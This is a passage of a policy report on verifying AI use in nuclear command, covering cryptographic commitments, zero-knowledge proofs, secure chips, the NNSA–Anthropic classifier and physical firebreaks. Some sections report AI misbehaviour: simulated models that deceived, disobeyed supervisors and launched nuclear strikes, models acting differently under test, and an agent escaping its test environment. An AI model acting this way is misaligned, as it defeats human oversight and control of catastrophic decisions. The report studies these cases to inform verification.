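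The bigger problem is that the state could falsify the records before committing to them. The inspectors could then open all 1,000 and find that every one matched the root, because a commitment proves only that a record has not changed since a certain date. Someone the inspecting state trusts therefore has to witness the tests, or at least a random selection of them. The witness would not need to see the sensor data. They could choose at random which of the prepared cases to run, watch a technician load the model, and make sure that the state publishes the root before anyone can edit the results.

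Inspectors could also learn secrets from the records they open. A full record would contain the sensor data, the correct answer and the model's answer. Fifty of these would show what kinds of attack the state prepares for and how faint a signal its satellites can detect. If the model had missed 30 launches in the 1,000 tests, there would be a 79 per cent chance that the opened records included at least one miss, which would give the inspectors an example of how to hide a missile. The state could instead commit to each field separately and open only the date, the software version and the result. This would protect the sensor data but make an invented record harder to spot.

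An ordinary computer can make a cryptographic commitment in a fraction of a second, and software companies have used the underlying hash functions for decades.

### Passports for warheads

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes how the US and Russia could use cryptographic commitments to track nuclear warheads. Each warhead would have a "passport".

1. When something happens to the warhead, such as a move or a repair, its owner writes an entry. The fields include the time, the location, the operation, the people responsible and the identity of parts that need regular replacement, such as the battery. Each entry also contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can quietly rewrite the warhead's history.
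2. The owner sends the other state a commitment to the entry, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules. A rule might say that dismantlement must happen at an agreed site, or that a certain rail journey must take 72 to 80 hours.
3. The other state checks the proof immediately and stores the commitment. It cannot tell which warhead the entry concerns, or even how many warheads have passports.
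4. At agreed intervals, it can ask the owner to open particular fields in particular entries.

The design lets states declare exceptions, because otherwise bad luck would sometimes make honest states look guilty. If a blizzard holds up a train for a day, the state that owns it cannot prove that the journey followed the rules. That state marks the entry as an exception and explains why, and the other state either accepts the explanation or takes the matter to a joint commission.

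Perry and Zhukov built working software and ran it on 151 invented cases. Retired Pentagon staff who knew both countries' inventory systems helped make the invented entries and rules realistic. On a rented cloud computer, each proof took about 33 minutes to generate, after four and a half minutes of preparation, and less than 25 milliseconds to check. They estimate that 10,000 updates a day over 30 years would need 22.3 gigabytes of storage, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Generating that many proofs would take about 260 such computers running around the clock, which a nuclear superpower could afford. The wider project team showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

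Disclosing a few fields can reveal more than their contents. In one of the examples, Russia asks about one entry and learns that it records maintenance in Texas. Because the rules limit what may come before maintenance, Russia can also deduce that the previous entry marked the warhead as inactive and was made at the same place. A government would have to work out these deductions before agreeing which questions a rival may ask.

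The protocol also depends on truthful national databases. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have strong reasons to keep theirs accurate, because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and because spies or satellites might expose a second, false database. This argument is persuasive for warheads already in the database, but a warhead that the state never enters would produce no commitments.

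A similar passport could record an AI model's training, testing, installation and retraining, with a rule that every version must be tested before it enters service. But a state has less reason to keep this record accurate, because deleting a failed test causes the state no immediate trouble.

### Proving a calculation

A state might want to show that its model raised no more than two false alarms in the 1,000 committed tests without revealing any of them. Zero-knowledge methods, which can be used physically to compare two warheads, can also be used digitally to verify any calculation, including every multiplication in a neural network.

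*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the usual steps. The prover commits to the model's weights, rewrites the calculation as a large set of equations in whole numbers, and then convinces the checker that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The checker tests a few random points, where a false claim would almost certainly be exposed, so it does not need to repeat the calculation.

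Much of this verification uses a method called sumcheck. For example, a prover might claim that the values of f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy add up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the two cases for y and sends the result, g(x) = 5x + 3. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random number, say 4, and notes that g(4) = 23.
2. The prover sets x to 4 and sends h(y) = 7y + 8. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 15 = 23. It picks another random number, say 5, and notes that h(5) = 43.
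3. The checker calculates f(4, 5) = 8 + 15 + 20 = 43 and accepts the claim.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula for g. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would give the right value at the checker's random number only by luck. In real systems the checker chooses from billions of numbers or more, so the chance of this is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. Neural networks consist largely of long sums, so the method suits them well. In a real proof, f contains the secret weights, so the checker gets the last value from the prover's commitment instead of calculating it. The prover also has to mask its messages with random numbers, because unmasked messages would gradually reveal the weights.

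Checking a proof is fast, but generating one takes far more computing than running the model. The figures below come from different hardware, so they are not directly comparable. A token is a word or part of a word.

| System | Model | Reported time to generate a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, a small older model | 21.8 seconds for one run | Yes |
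| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens a second | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Anthropic warns that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the code may not match exactly. Anthropic has no plans to deploy the system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

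*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes the competing system in the table, notes that a FlashProve proof normally checks only a single token, the most likely one after a given stretch of text. Sable checks the whole reply, but it is not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights, which is fewer than the roughly 30,000 clean tests needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

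These systems also work on a converted version of the model, because rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic can vary from one run to the next. Solberg found that the converted 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original only 86 per cent of the time, though it scored almost as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A state would have to test and deploy the converted version, because otherwise the proof would apply to a different model from the one in service.

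Some published figures are estimates and need careful reading. *NanoZK* (2026) labels its larger results as projections from smaller experiments. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers a useful task, proving that a trained model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, but it calculates its times by adding up those of separate operations on artificial data.

A model that sorts missile launches from forest fires could be far smaller than a modern chatbot. Qu, Sun and colleagues built the prover in *zkGPT* for language models, but GPT-2 is a reasonable stand-in for size. At 21.8 seconds per proof, 1,000 proofs would take about six hours and 30,000 about eight days. The time needed is therefore not a good reason to avoid trying such proofs on small models.

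Even a perfect proof does not show that the test cases were realistic or correctly labelled. An AI that mistook a recording like the 1979 training tape for a real attack could still have a valid proof that its calculations were correct. A state might also test 20 models in private and present only the best. To prevent this, it could commit to one model before letting the inspector choose the tests at random from a larger pool.

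### Attestation by secure chips

Attestation is much faster than proving every step of a computation, because the chip only signs a statement about what it is running. The manufacturer stores a secret signing key in the chip. When a program loads, the chip hashes it. The inspector sends a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together, so nobody can reuse an old answer. The inspector checks the signature with a public key from the manufacturer.

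Some chips have a sealed area designed to stop the computer's owner from reading or changing what is inside. One state could load its secret model into this area, and its rival could load secret test cases. The chip would run the tests, release only a signed pass or fail result, and erase everything else. The model's owner would not learn the test cases, so it could not train the model to pass them.

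This runs at close to normal speed, and companies already sell chips that do it. But Xia and colleagues note that users have to trust the manufacturer and the design of the sealed area. They also have to trust that nobody has extracted the key, since anyone who had it could sign whatever they liked. That is a reasonable risk for a company renting computers from a cloud provider. The risk is much greater if the chip spends months inside a rival's weapons laboratory, where skilled physicists have a strong motive to take it apart.

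### Calculating with encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers while they remain encrypted. The party doing the calculation never sees the data, and only someone with the key can read the answer. Each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and the computer must regularly reduce that noise, which makes the method very slow.

In *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, Turturica and Iancu (2023) tried this on simulated measurements. Their method uses the same photon effect as the MIT group's. One copy of a neural network processes the measurements of a reference warhead, and an identical copy processes those of the item under inspection. A final layer converts the difference between their outputs into a similarity score from 0 to 1.

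The full measurement covers 900 points, each with eight detectors and 750 energy levels. Without encryption, the network classified 93.8 per cent of these simulated cases correctly. The network was too large to run with encryption because the software could handle only seven-bit numbers (128 possible values). Turturica and Iancu therefore built a smaller network that used one point and one detector, and tested it on 34 samples.

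The small network classified all 34 items correctly without encryption and averaged 93.4 per cent accuracy over 16 encrypted runs. In the encrypted runs, it accepted no fakes but rejected more than a fifth of the genuine warheads. Rejecting a genuine warhead is a safer mistake than accepting a fake, because inspectors can measure the item again. The encrypted test took about 350 hours on a single processor thread, and it is unclear whether this covers one run or all 16. The study shows that the calculation is possible, but it did not use a real warhead or detector.

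The proposed inspection involves three parties. The host measures the item, the inspector brings a reference warhead known to be genuine, and an independent authority runs the network on encrypted data. The authority keeps the network secret because a host with a copy could search for a fake that would pass as genuine. Turturica and Iancu leave how to handle the encryption keys to later work, which is a serious omission. If only the host can decrypt the answer, it can lie about the result, but an inspector with the key could also decrypt the measurements. Each side could hold half of the key, but they would then have to agree on equipment that joins the halves only to decrypt the final answer.

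States could also calculate a joint result without any state or outside authority seeing all the data. Suppose three states want to know how many false alarms they had in total. The first had four, so it picks three random-looking numbers that add up to 4, such as 90, −31 and −55, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other two do the same with their own counts. Each state then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the true total. This wouldn't keep the counts secret between only two states, since each could subtract its own count from the total to find the other's. But two states could use a related method to compare lists of known faults and learn only which faults appear on both.

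As Xia and colleagues point out, these methods provide confidentiality rather than verification. If a state falsely reports zero false alarms, the total will be wrong and nobody will know. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that the same techniques can also make it possible to check, with little extra computation, which model a hosting company has run. That would help detect falsified calculations but not falsified data.

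### Training without pooling data

In federated learning, several sites train one model without sending each other their data. Each site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy. A coordinator collects the new weights, averages them and sends the average back, and the sites repeat this many times.

The average can still give away a lot when there are only two sites. Suppose one state has 300 recordings and arrives at 0.8 for a certain weight, while another has 100 recordings and arrives at 0.4. The weighted average is

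(300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.7.

The second state knows its own weight and the sizes of the two collections, so it can easily calculate the other state's weight, 0.8. Repeating this over millions of weights and many rounds could let it reconstruct features of the other state's recordings, especially unusual ones.

Federated learning requires only slightly more resources than ordinary training, and companies already use it on data held on people's phones. It does not verify the quality of anyone's data or prevent data poisoning. It looks like the least suitable of these methods for rivals, but it might be useful to laboratories within one country, or to the US and Britain, if their rules allow the resulting model to combine the information.

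### Adding noise to results

A state could publish its test results with some random error added. The usual standard, differential privacy, limits how much a single record can affect what outsiders see. For any possible result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(same result without the record),

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and better protection.

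Suppose a model raised 12 false alarms in 1,000 tests and the state chooses ε = 0.5. The standard method adds a random number with an average size of 1/ε, or 2, so the state might publish 14. Including or excluding any one test could then change the probability of that result by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.65. This protection weakens as the state publishes more figures about the same tests. After 12 such figures, the ε values add up to 6 and the factor could reach about 400.

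Adding noise to a total is easy, but it protects individual records, while an armed force often wants to hide the overall pattern. A rival who reads "about 14 failures" still knows roughly how often the model fails. The method is more useful for hiding whether the tests included a particular secret event.

Noise also lets a dishonest state choose a convenient figure and call the difference random. A zero-knowledge proof can prevent this. Xia and colleagues list a system, VeriDP, that proves a developer added the promised noise while training a model. VeriDP takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, for models of up to 11.2 million weights. At the slower speed, one pass through 100,000 examples would take about ten days.

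### The nuclear conversation classifier

A government can sometimes avoid most of these measures by sharing only conclusions drawn from its secrets. In August 2025, NNSA and Anthropic announced a classifier that spots worrying conversations about nuclear weapons between users and Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the aim as distinguishing a scientist with questions about reactors from a spy looking for weapon secrets.

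NNSA staff first spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier. Anthropic received the signs without the weapon data that explained why they mattered.

Testing the classifier was difficult because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they instead used more than 300 artificial prompts, some harmful and some innocent. NNSA checked the classifier's answers and suggested changes, and Anthropic repeated the process.

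The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the innocent ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the prompts were innocent, or roughly 80 if there were 300 in total. With no false alarms in 80 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

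This is good evidence that a weapons agency can share useful knowledge without revealing the secrets behind it. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because the classifier deals with misuse of a public chatbot, and the two partners wanted the same result and were subject to the same country's laws. Anthropic also had to take the list largely on trust. A rival would wonder whether the list left out something important, and American officials would worry that it showed which design questions they considered most dangerous.

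Nuclear rivals could start by sharing information about faults in AI systems. American engineers who found a flaw in a secret warning model might write an artificial test that triggers the same flaw in an ordinary public model, and give Russia or China only that test. The other side could then run it privately and check the result for itself.

### Would rivals trust the chips and the code?

Rivals have good reasons to distrust each other's technology. If an American company made the chip, Chinese officials would suspect that American intelligence could forge its signatures, and American officials would suspect the same of a Chinese chip. The side that owns the secrets must also worry that foreign equipment might leak them.

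The US and Russia prefer different hash functions, SHA-256 and GOST, so Perry and Zhukov hash everything with both and join the results. To substitute a false record, a cheat would have to defeat both functions. Using both helps less with secrecy, because if either function somehow revealed its input, the other couldn't hide it. It is also slow. A hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs would need less than 1/200 as many equations as SHA-256 alone, but both governments would have to accept a newer function.

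Chips could work in the same way. The host could run each test on one chip from each country, and the inspector would accept only matching results. The host would find it harder to subvert the foreign chip than its own, but it would have to let that chip handle secret data and would probably refuse to let it leave the building afterwards.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a better answer because each side can use its own computers and write its own software. They need to agree only on the written specification. The inspector is responsible for any faults in its own checking program. FlashProve already comes with two checking programs, one fast and one slow, which agreed on every test proof. The slow one uses Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs by computer.

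The host should not borrow the program that generates its proofs, because malicious code could hide secrets in the random-looking numbers each proof contains. A 19-megabyte proof has enough room for millions of weights. Enter.co's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic credits Claude with finding improvements to the system, which would probably make foreign security services more wary of using it.

The mathematics can also fail. *ZKPs* (Kassaras and Maglaras, 2020) describes an unnoticed error in a published proof design that could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins in a cryptocurrency. It also explains that some proofs, including the type in the warhead protocol, need secret random numbers during a one-time setup, and that anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs later. The two governments could generate the numbers jointly, so that forgery would require both to cheat,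 or choose a newer type of proof that needs no such setup.

Rivals could look for such weaknesses together, since Bucknall and colleagues rank verification research among the safer subjects for cooperation. They could begin with a harmless model, such as one that distinguishes forest fires from gas flares in public satellite images. Each side would try to pass off a false test result and extract the other's hidden data, and both would publish any methods that worked.

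## Can anyone verify what AI does in nuclear command?

Two rivals could perfect their proofs on a forest-fire model and still not know what AI does in each other's nuclear command systems. Such a proof shows that a particular model gave particular answers, but not whether the armed forces use that model, which other machines it connects to, or who acts on its answers. Herbert Lin, who studies technology and security at Stanford, thinks no inspection could settle these questions with confidence.

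### Lin's argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin notes that in past nuclear arms control, a state could generally see the weapons it wanted to limit. Satellites could observe missile tests and the construction of submarines and missile silos. But AI work is mostly civilian and happens behind closed doors. Lin argues that on-site inspectors would not do much better. They could not tell what a computer was doing without viewing the code actually running on it, and a determined state could fairly easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, or for any other military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

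An official American commission on AI similarly judged that arms control for AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable" (quoted in Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*), although it also wanted the government to look for technical solutions.

Satellites can detect some of the equipment that military software needs, though Lin is right that they cannot detect the software itself. The agreements he has in mind would stop states from using AI to prepare a disarming first strike. To find an enemy's submarines, for example, a state needs sensors and vessels at sea as well as an AI model, and its rivals can observe some of that equipment. Governments can also learn from spies and defectors about programs that satellites cannot photograph.

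His claim that inspectors must view the running code is too strong. In principle, attestation can identify a program without anyone reading it, though few governments would let a rival's chip into a command centre. Inspectors also may not always need to know what a computer is doing. If it has no connection to the launch equipment, it cannot send a launch order, whatever code it runs.

The point about disguise is the hardest to answer. A learned model's weights contain no statement of its purpose, and the same model could sort satellite images for a farmer or a targeting officer. Even ordinary software can change what a weapon is for. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that an American warship used a missile-defence interceptor as an anti-satellite weapon in February 2008. The Navy had changed the software and added instruments but had not modified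 the missile itself, so an inspector who had examined it a year earlier would have found nothing unusual.

Lin is therefore probably right that inspectors could not confirm with high confidence that a state lacks a particular AI capability. But an agreement can work with less confidence if cheating brings little reward. Three independent checks that each had a 15 per cent chance of exposing a violation would together have a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.85³). That might deter a state from breaking a rule on safety tests, though surely not from hiding an AI capability that could win it a nuclear war.

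### Limits on capability and promises about people

Lin's argument applies mainly to limits on capability, such as a ban on AI that tracks submarines or on all AI in early warning. Governments have instead promised human control over nuclear use. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, stresses this difference in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, where he calls "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" summary of the restriction he supports. He expects AI to be very useful for early warning and wants to bar it only from deciding to use nuclear weapons.

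Inspectors checking a ban on AI in NC3 would have to establish that a network of perhaps 200 systems contained none. Checking for human control would be easier, though still hard. They would look for a person at a known point in the procedure, with the information and time to say no. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on the US National Security Council staff, told ChinaTalk that making such promises real means understanding how each country's armed forces use AI, which is a well-kept secret.

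A promise of human control can also be too vague to verify. Lin imagines an automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader, with no human involved until the leader decides. This would satisfy a literal promise to keep a human in the loop, and an inspector who watched the leader decide would find no violation, even though the leader's only information came from the AI.

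States still dispute what human control means, but inspectors could verify it only if its definition included specific steps. The definition might require an analyst to look at the raw sensor data, or an officer to telephone the radar station.

### The limits of examining a model

Even if a government let inspectors examine its warning model, the software they saw might not be the software in use. Inspectors can seal and follow a warhead, but a program can have any number of identical copies, and a matching hash shows only that one machine held the approved version at that moment. A command system may also have backup sites, aircraft and mobile posts, each with its own computers. If one of 40 machines ran different software and inspectors checked ten at random, they would have a one in four chance of checking that machine.

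The owner could also change the software after the visit. Altmann points out that soon after inspectors leave, the owner of an armed drone might replace its approved software with a version that can attack without human command. Honest owners change software too, to repair faults and keep out hackers. With monthly updates and yearly inspections, the version the inspectors had seen would be in service for about one month in twelve.

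Access for verification would probably be worst in a crisis. Baker reports that START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let either side suspend almost all monitoring while it dispersed its forces, because neither side would accept limits on measures to help its forces survive. Governments would surely want the same exception for AI in nuclear command.

Even if inspectors knew they had the right model and that nobody would change it, they could not predict from its weights how it would behave in a crisis unlike any of its tests. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), Fujimoto and Benz of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory write that there is no method for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

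They rely partly on two sets of simulations. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national decision-makers, who could negotiate, send messages, launch cyber attacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found cases where models used deception or disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Models that reasoned more before acting were not safer.

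All these models are now old, and no government has proposed giving a chatbot such a role. The results still illustrate the inspectors' problem, because the worst actions were rare and hard to predict. A model could behave well in hundreds of simulated crises and do something terrible in the next. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if governments used models like these to make decisions. This conclusion is too broad, since inspectors could still count a country's missiles however its leaders made decisions. It is much more plausible for an agreement about how the models themselves behave.

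### Interpretability and formal proofs

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. They might find numbers that rise whenever the sensor data contain sunlit clouds, then test whether the network classifies those clouds as missiles. This could one day let inspectors look for a dangerous tendency inside the network instead of waiting for a test to trigger it.

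As of 2026, interpretability methods are not good enough for a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz judge that they cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. Arms control has usually relied on physical measurements with agreed standards. When American inspectors counted neutrons from a Soviet missile canister, physicists on both sides knew what the count meant. Two interpretability researchers might disagree about what they found in the same weights, even without hostile governments behind them. They would also need full access to the weights, which a government would be least willing to give. For now, these methods are more useful to a state's own engineers than to foreign inspectors.

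Another possibility is to prove mathematically that a model cannot make a certain mistake. The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that good average performance is insufficient in nuclear command, and that leaders need provable guarantees about the worst case. A simple warning model shows what this means. Suppose it calculates

score = 0.6b + 0.4c − 0.5,

where b is brightness and c is rate of climb, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and it raises an alarm if the score is above 0. If forest fires never exceed 0.7 for brightness and 0.1 for climb, the highest score that any fire can produce is

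0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.04.

No such fire can therefore cause an alarm. This covers every possible combination within the limits, which no number of tests could do.

The proof holds only if the inputs stay within those limits. If a sensor fault made a fire of the same brightness appear to climb at 0.25, the score would be 0.02 and the alarm would sound. In a deep network, the uncertainty in each layer feeds into the next, which makes a useful worst case much harder to calculate. Such a proof also could not have prevented the false alarm of 1979, because the data on the training tape fell within the limits of a real attack.

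### Checks around the software

Inspectors may learn more by checking what surrounds the software than by studying the software itself. The table compares four ways to do this. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed the last one, for remotely controlled weapons, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013).

| Check | What an inspector would see | Secrets at risk | Breach it could miss |
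|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of launch systems | Cables and cabinets, with no link from the AI computers to the launch equipment | Location and layout of command posts | Officers who follow the AI's advice without question |
| One-way data links | A device that can carry data in one direction only | Position of the links and amount of traffic | Bad advice travelling in the permitted direction |
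| Sealed records of human steps | Hashes at first, and a few opened records later | Procedures, staffing and speed of response | A person who approves whatever the AI suggests |
| Gubrud and Altmann's attack records | Hashes from the operator's console and the weapon, then selected videos and commands | Tactics and quality of sensors | A forbidden option that nobody has used yet |

Physical separation matters more now that AI agents have escaped environments meant to contain them. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that broke out of a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The article acknowledges that this does not prove a language model could penetrate nuclear command, but argues that assurances about a model's behaviour are insufficient and that layers of "firebreaks" should keep AI tools away from any data or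 function beyond their authorised role.

The difficulty is deciding where the nuclear system ends. According to Lin, NC3 has never been completely isolated from the rest of the world. It uses commercial satellites, shares equipment with conventional forces and depends on civilian infrastructure, so a fault in an AI system elsewhere could affect it. Lin's rough assessment is that people could switch the AI off and carry on without it in force management, sometimes in planning and, depending on the system, in situation monitoring, but not in decision-making or force direction. If he is right, separation would be easiest in logistics and hardest in decision-making and force direction, where a mistake would matter most.

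A government could limit the secrets inspectors learn by inviting them to a new command post before it goes into service, while it holds no secret material. The inspectors could trace every cable and photograph the sealed cabinets. The government might alter the wiring later, but that takes longer than changing software and leaves more evidence for inspectors to find on their next visit.

One-way links suit systems that need to share some data. A typical device has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. A launch network could use one to send missile readiness reports to an AI planning tool that had no way to reply. Because the device is simple and needs no memory, inspectors could pick one at random from a batch and take it home to dismantle. But a warning system has to send information towards the commander, so a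 one-way link cannot protect the commander from a false warning.

Sealed records would let inspectors check whether people do the jobs that a government has promised to leave to them. Warning crews assess space launches and missile tests, so inspectors could check their work without waiting for a nuclear attack. Suppose a crew handles 300 of these events a year. For each one, it records what the analyst saw, how long the review took and who made the decision, then gives the other state a hash of the record. The other state's own satellites detect many of the same launches, so it would notice some missing entries. If the AI had passed on 30 of the 300 without human review, inspectors who opened 20 records at random would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 30.

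These records are weak evidence of how the crew would act in a real attack, when it would have less time and more reason to defer to the machine. They also cannot show whether another model elsewhere in the system had already distorted the analyst's information, which is Shanahan's worry.

### Proving human control after an attack

Gubrud and Altmann agree with Lin about software, calling it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option in its code. They also think armed forces would find the attempt far too intrusive. They propose that states keep their code secret and prove, after each attack, that a person ordered it.

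1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video that includes the operator's hands on the controls. It also records the identities of the operator and the responsible commander, who might each need a physical key to use the weapon.
2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", so called because its design is open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command.
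3. The console sends the hash to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. The command must have come first.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits.
5. Months later, when the information is no longer useful to an enemy, the organisation asks for some of the original records and checks them against the hashes.

Altmann suggests that the organisation ask about attacks chosen at random or about suspicious ones. An attack would be suspicious if a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or if a swarm would have needed an unrealistic number of operators. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record remote attacks and hashing software is widely used. The scheme still needs testing, especially against cheating and for weapons that destroy themselves when they strike.

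The records can more easily prove that someone gave a command than that the person thought about it. They also don't stop a state from preparing an autonomous mode and saving it for a major war. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann therefore combine the records with routine inspections and national intelligence, which they think would reveal any forbidden programme large enough to be a serious threat. That is reasonable for a fleet of autonomous drones, which needs a lot of outdoor testing, but less convincing for software in a bunker.

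Gubrud and Altmann wrote their proposal for conventional weapons and said that strategic matters might need stronger measures. For nuclear weapons, proof would arrive after a strike, when there might be nobody left to examine it. The proposal could be more useful for conventional attacks that might start a nuclear war. Lin worries about AI that can order attacks on satellites, because the victim may depend on the same satellites for nuclear warning. He notes that no political commitment to human control covers anti-satellite operations. If a warning satellite failed during a crisis, sealed records of recent launches could help a state show that it had not attacked the satellite through machine error, but diplomats would need those records within hours.

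### Large computing centres and small models

People who are more optimistic than Lin about verifying AI agreements usually have a different target of verification in mind. Baker's study of nuclear verification asks whether each obstacle to inspecting AI resembles one that states have already overcome. He finds encouraging precedents for dealing with secrecy. The US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Hosts escorted inspectors everywhere and examined their equipment on arrival, and monitoring cameras did not transmit live pictures. An IAEA report that he quotes says there had been no substantiated case of the agency leaking a country's confidential information since 1970, though the agency is not a neutral judge of its own leaks.

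Baker also explains why IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, some of which was in buildings next to ones they visited. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any undeclared plants, and that governments would not accept inspectors with wider powers. Each country had to ratify the wider powers that followed, whereas inspectors could adopt some new technology after only a majority vote. He advises giving an AI inspectorate flexible powers from the start. An agreement on nuclear command that covered only the AI systems a state chose to declare would repeat the negotiators' mistake.

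However, Baker's optimism applies only to large-scale training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), likewise covers thousands of chips running for months. It describes six largely independent "layers" of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers think these layers could eventually give states real confidence, but that the hardware-based methods will probably be possible to evade until research makes substantial progress.

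Large computing centres are a good subject for inspection because they are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) observes that intelligence agencies probably know where the big ones are already. A warning model may need nothing of the kind. By a common rule of thumb for language models, training takes about six operations for each weight and each piece of data. A small model of this type with 10 million weights, trained on a billion pieces of data, would need

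6 × 10⁷ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A single modern AI chip doing 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish training the small model in about three minutes. Ten thousand such chips running for three months could do almost 400 million times as much computation. Inspectors could therefore account for every hour of computing at every large data centre in a country without learning anything about the small model.

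Checks on large data centres would reveal more if the military used a frontier language model, because a developer needs such a centre to train one. The checks might show that the model existed and had passed certain tests, but not where copies of it went afterwards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the spread of copied model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

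Fujimoto and Benz propose research into limits on the computing power used for military AI. They hypothesize that computing power predicts risk better in military uses than in AI generally. This may be true of systems that plan campaigns or control swarms, but it seems unlikely in nuclear command, where the danger depends more on what a model connects to and who believes it than on its size.

The methods based on people depend on how many people know about a violation, not on the size of the model. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 86 per cent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). If only 20 know, it is 4 per cent. A large computing centre might employ hundreds of people, while a secret change to a warning model might need only a small team, all of whom have security clearances and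 face prison if they talk to a foreign inspector.

### The risk from monitoring equipment

Monitoring equipment can endanger the computer it monitors. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could compromise sensitive information, and they want both sides to vet any monitoring devices extensively. The stakes are higher in nuclear command. A device attached to a warning network would give hackers another piece of hardware to compromise, and a fault in it might disrupt the network. Even a power meter with no access to data could reveal when a command post becomes busy, which would be useful to an enemy.

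The precautions from past treaties would help, but letting the host examine the inspectors' equipment may also give the host a chance to tamper with it. Designers of information barriers have faced the same problem. Baker and colleagues also advise caution with devices that can enforce a rule as well as check it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. For nuclear command, a stricter rule that no monitoring device can switch anything off seems wise.

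Methods that require no connection are therefore the most promising. Inspectors can trace a cable by eye. The hash of a sealed record is usually about 64 characters, so an officer can copy it onto paper and hand it over.

### Limits on weapons instead of software

Governments could also limit the weapons that make them want fast AI. Although Lin has doubts about AI agreements, he suggests banning anti-satellite weapons, weapons that strike the ground from space, and submarine-launched missiles that fly a low, quick path to their targets. Each ban would give leaders more time to decide and so reduce the pressure to rely on AI. Radars and satellites can observe at least some of the tests that such weapons need.

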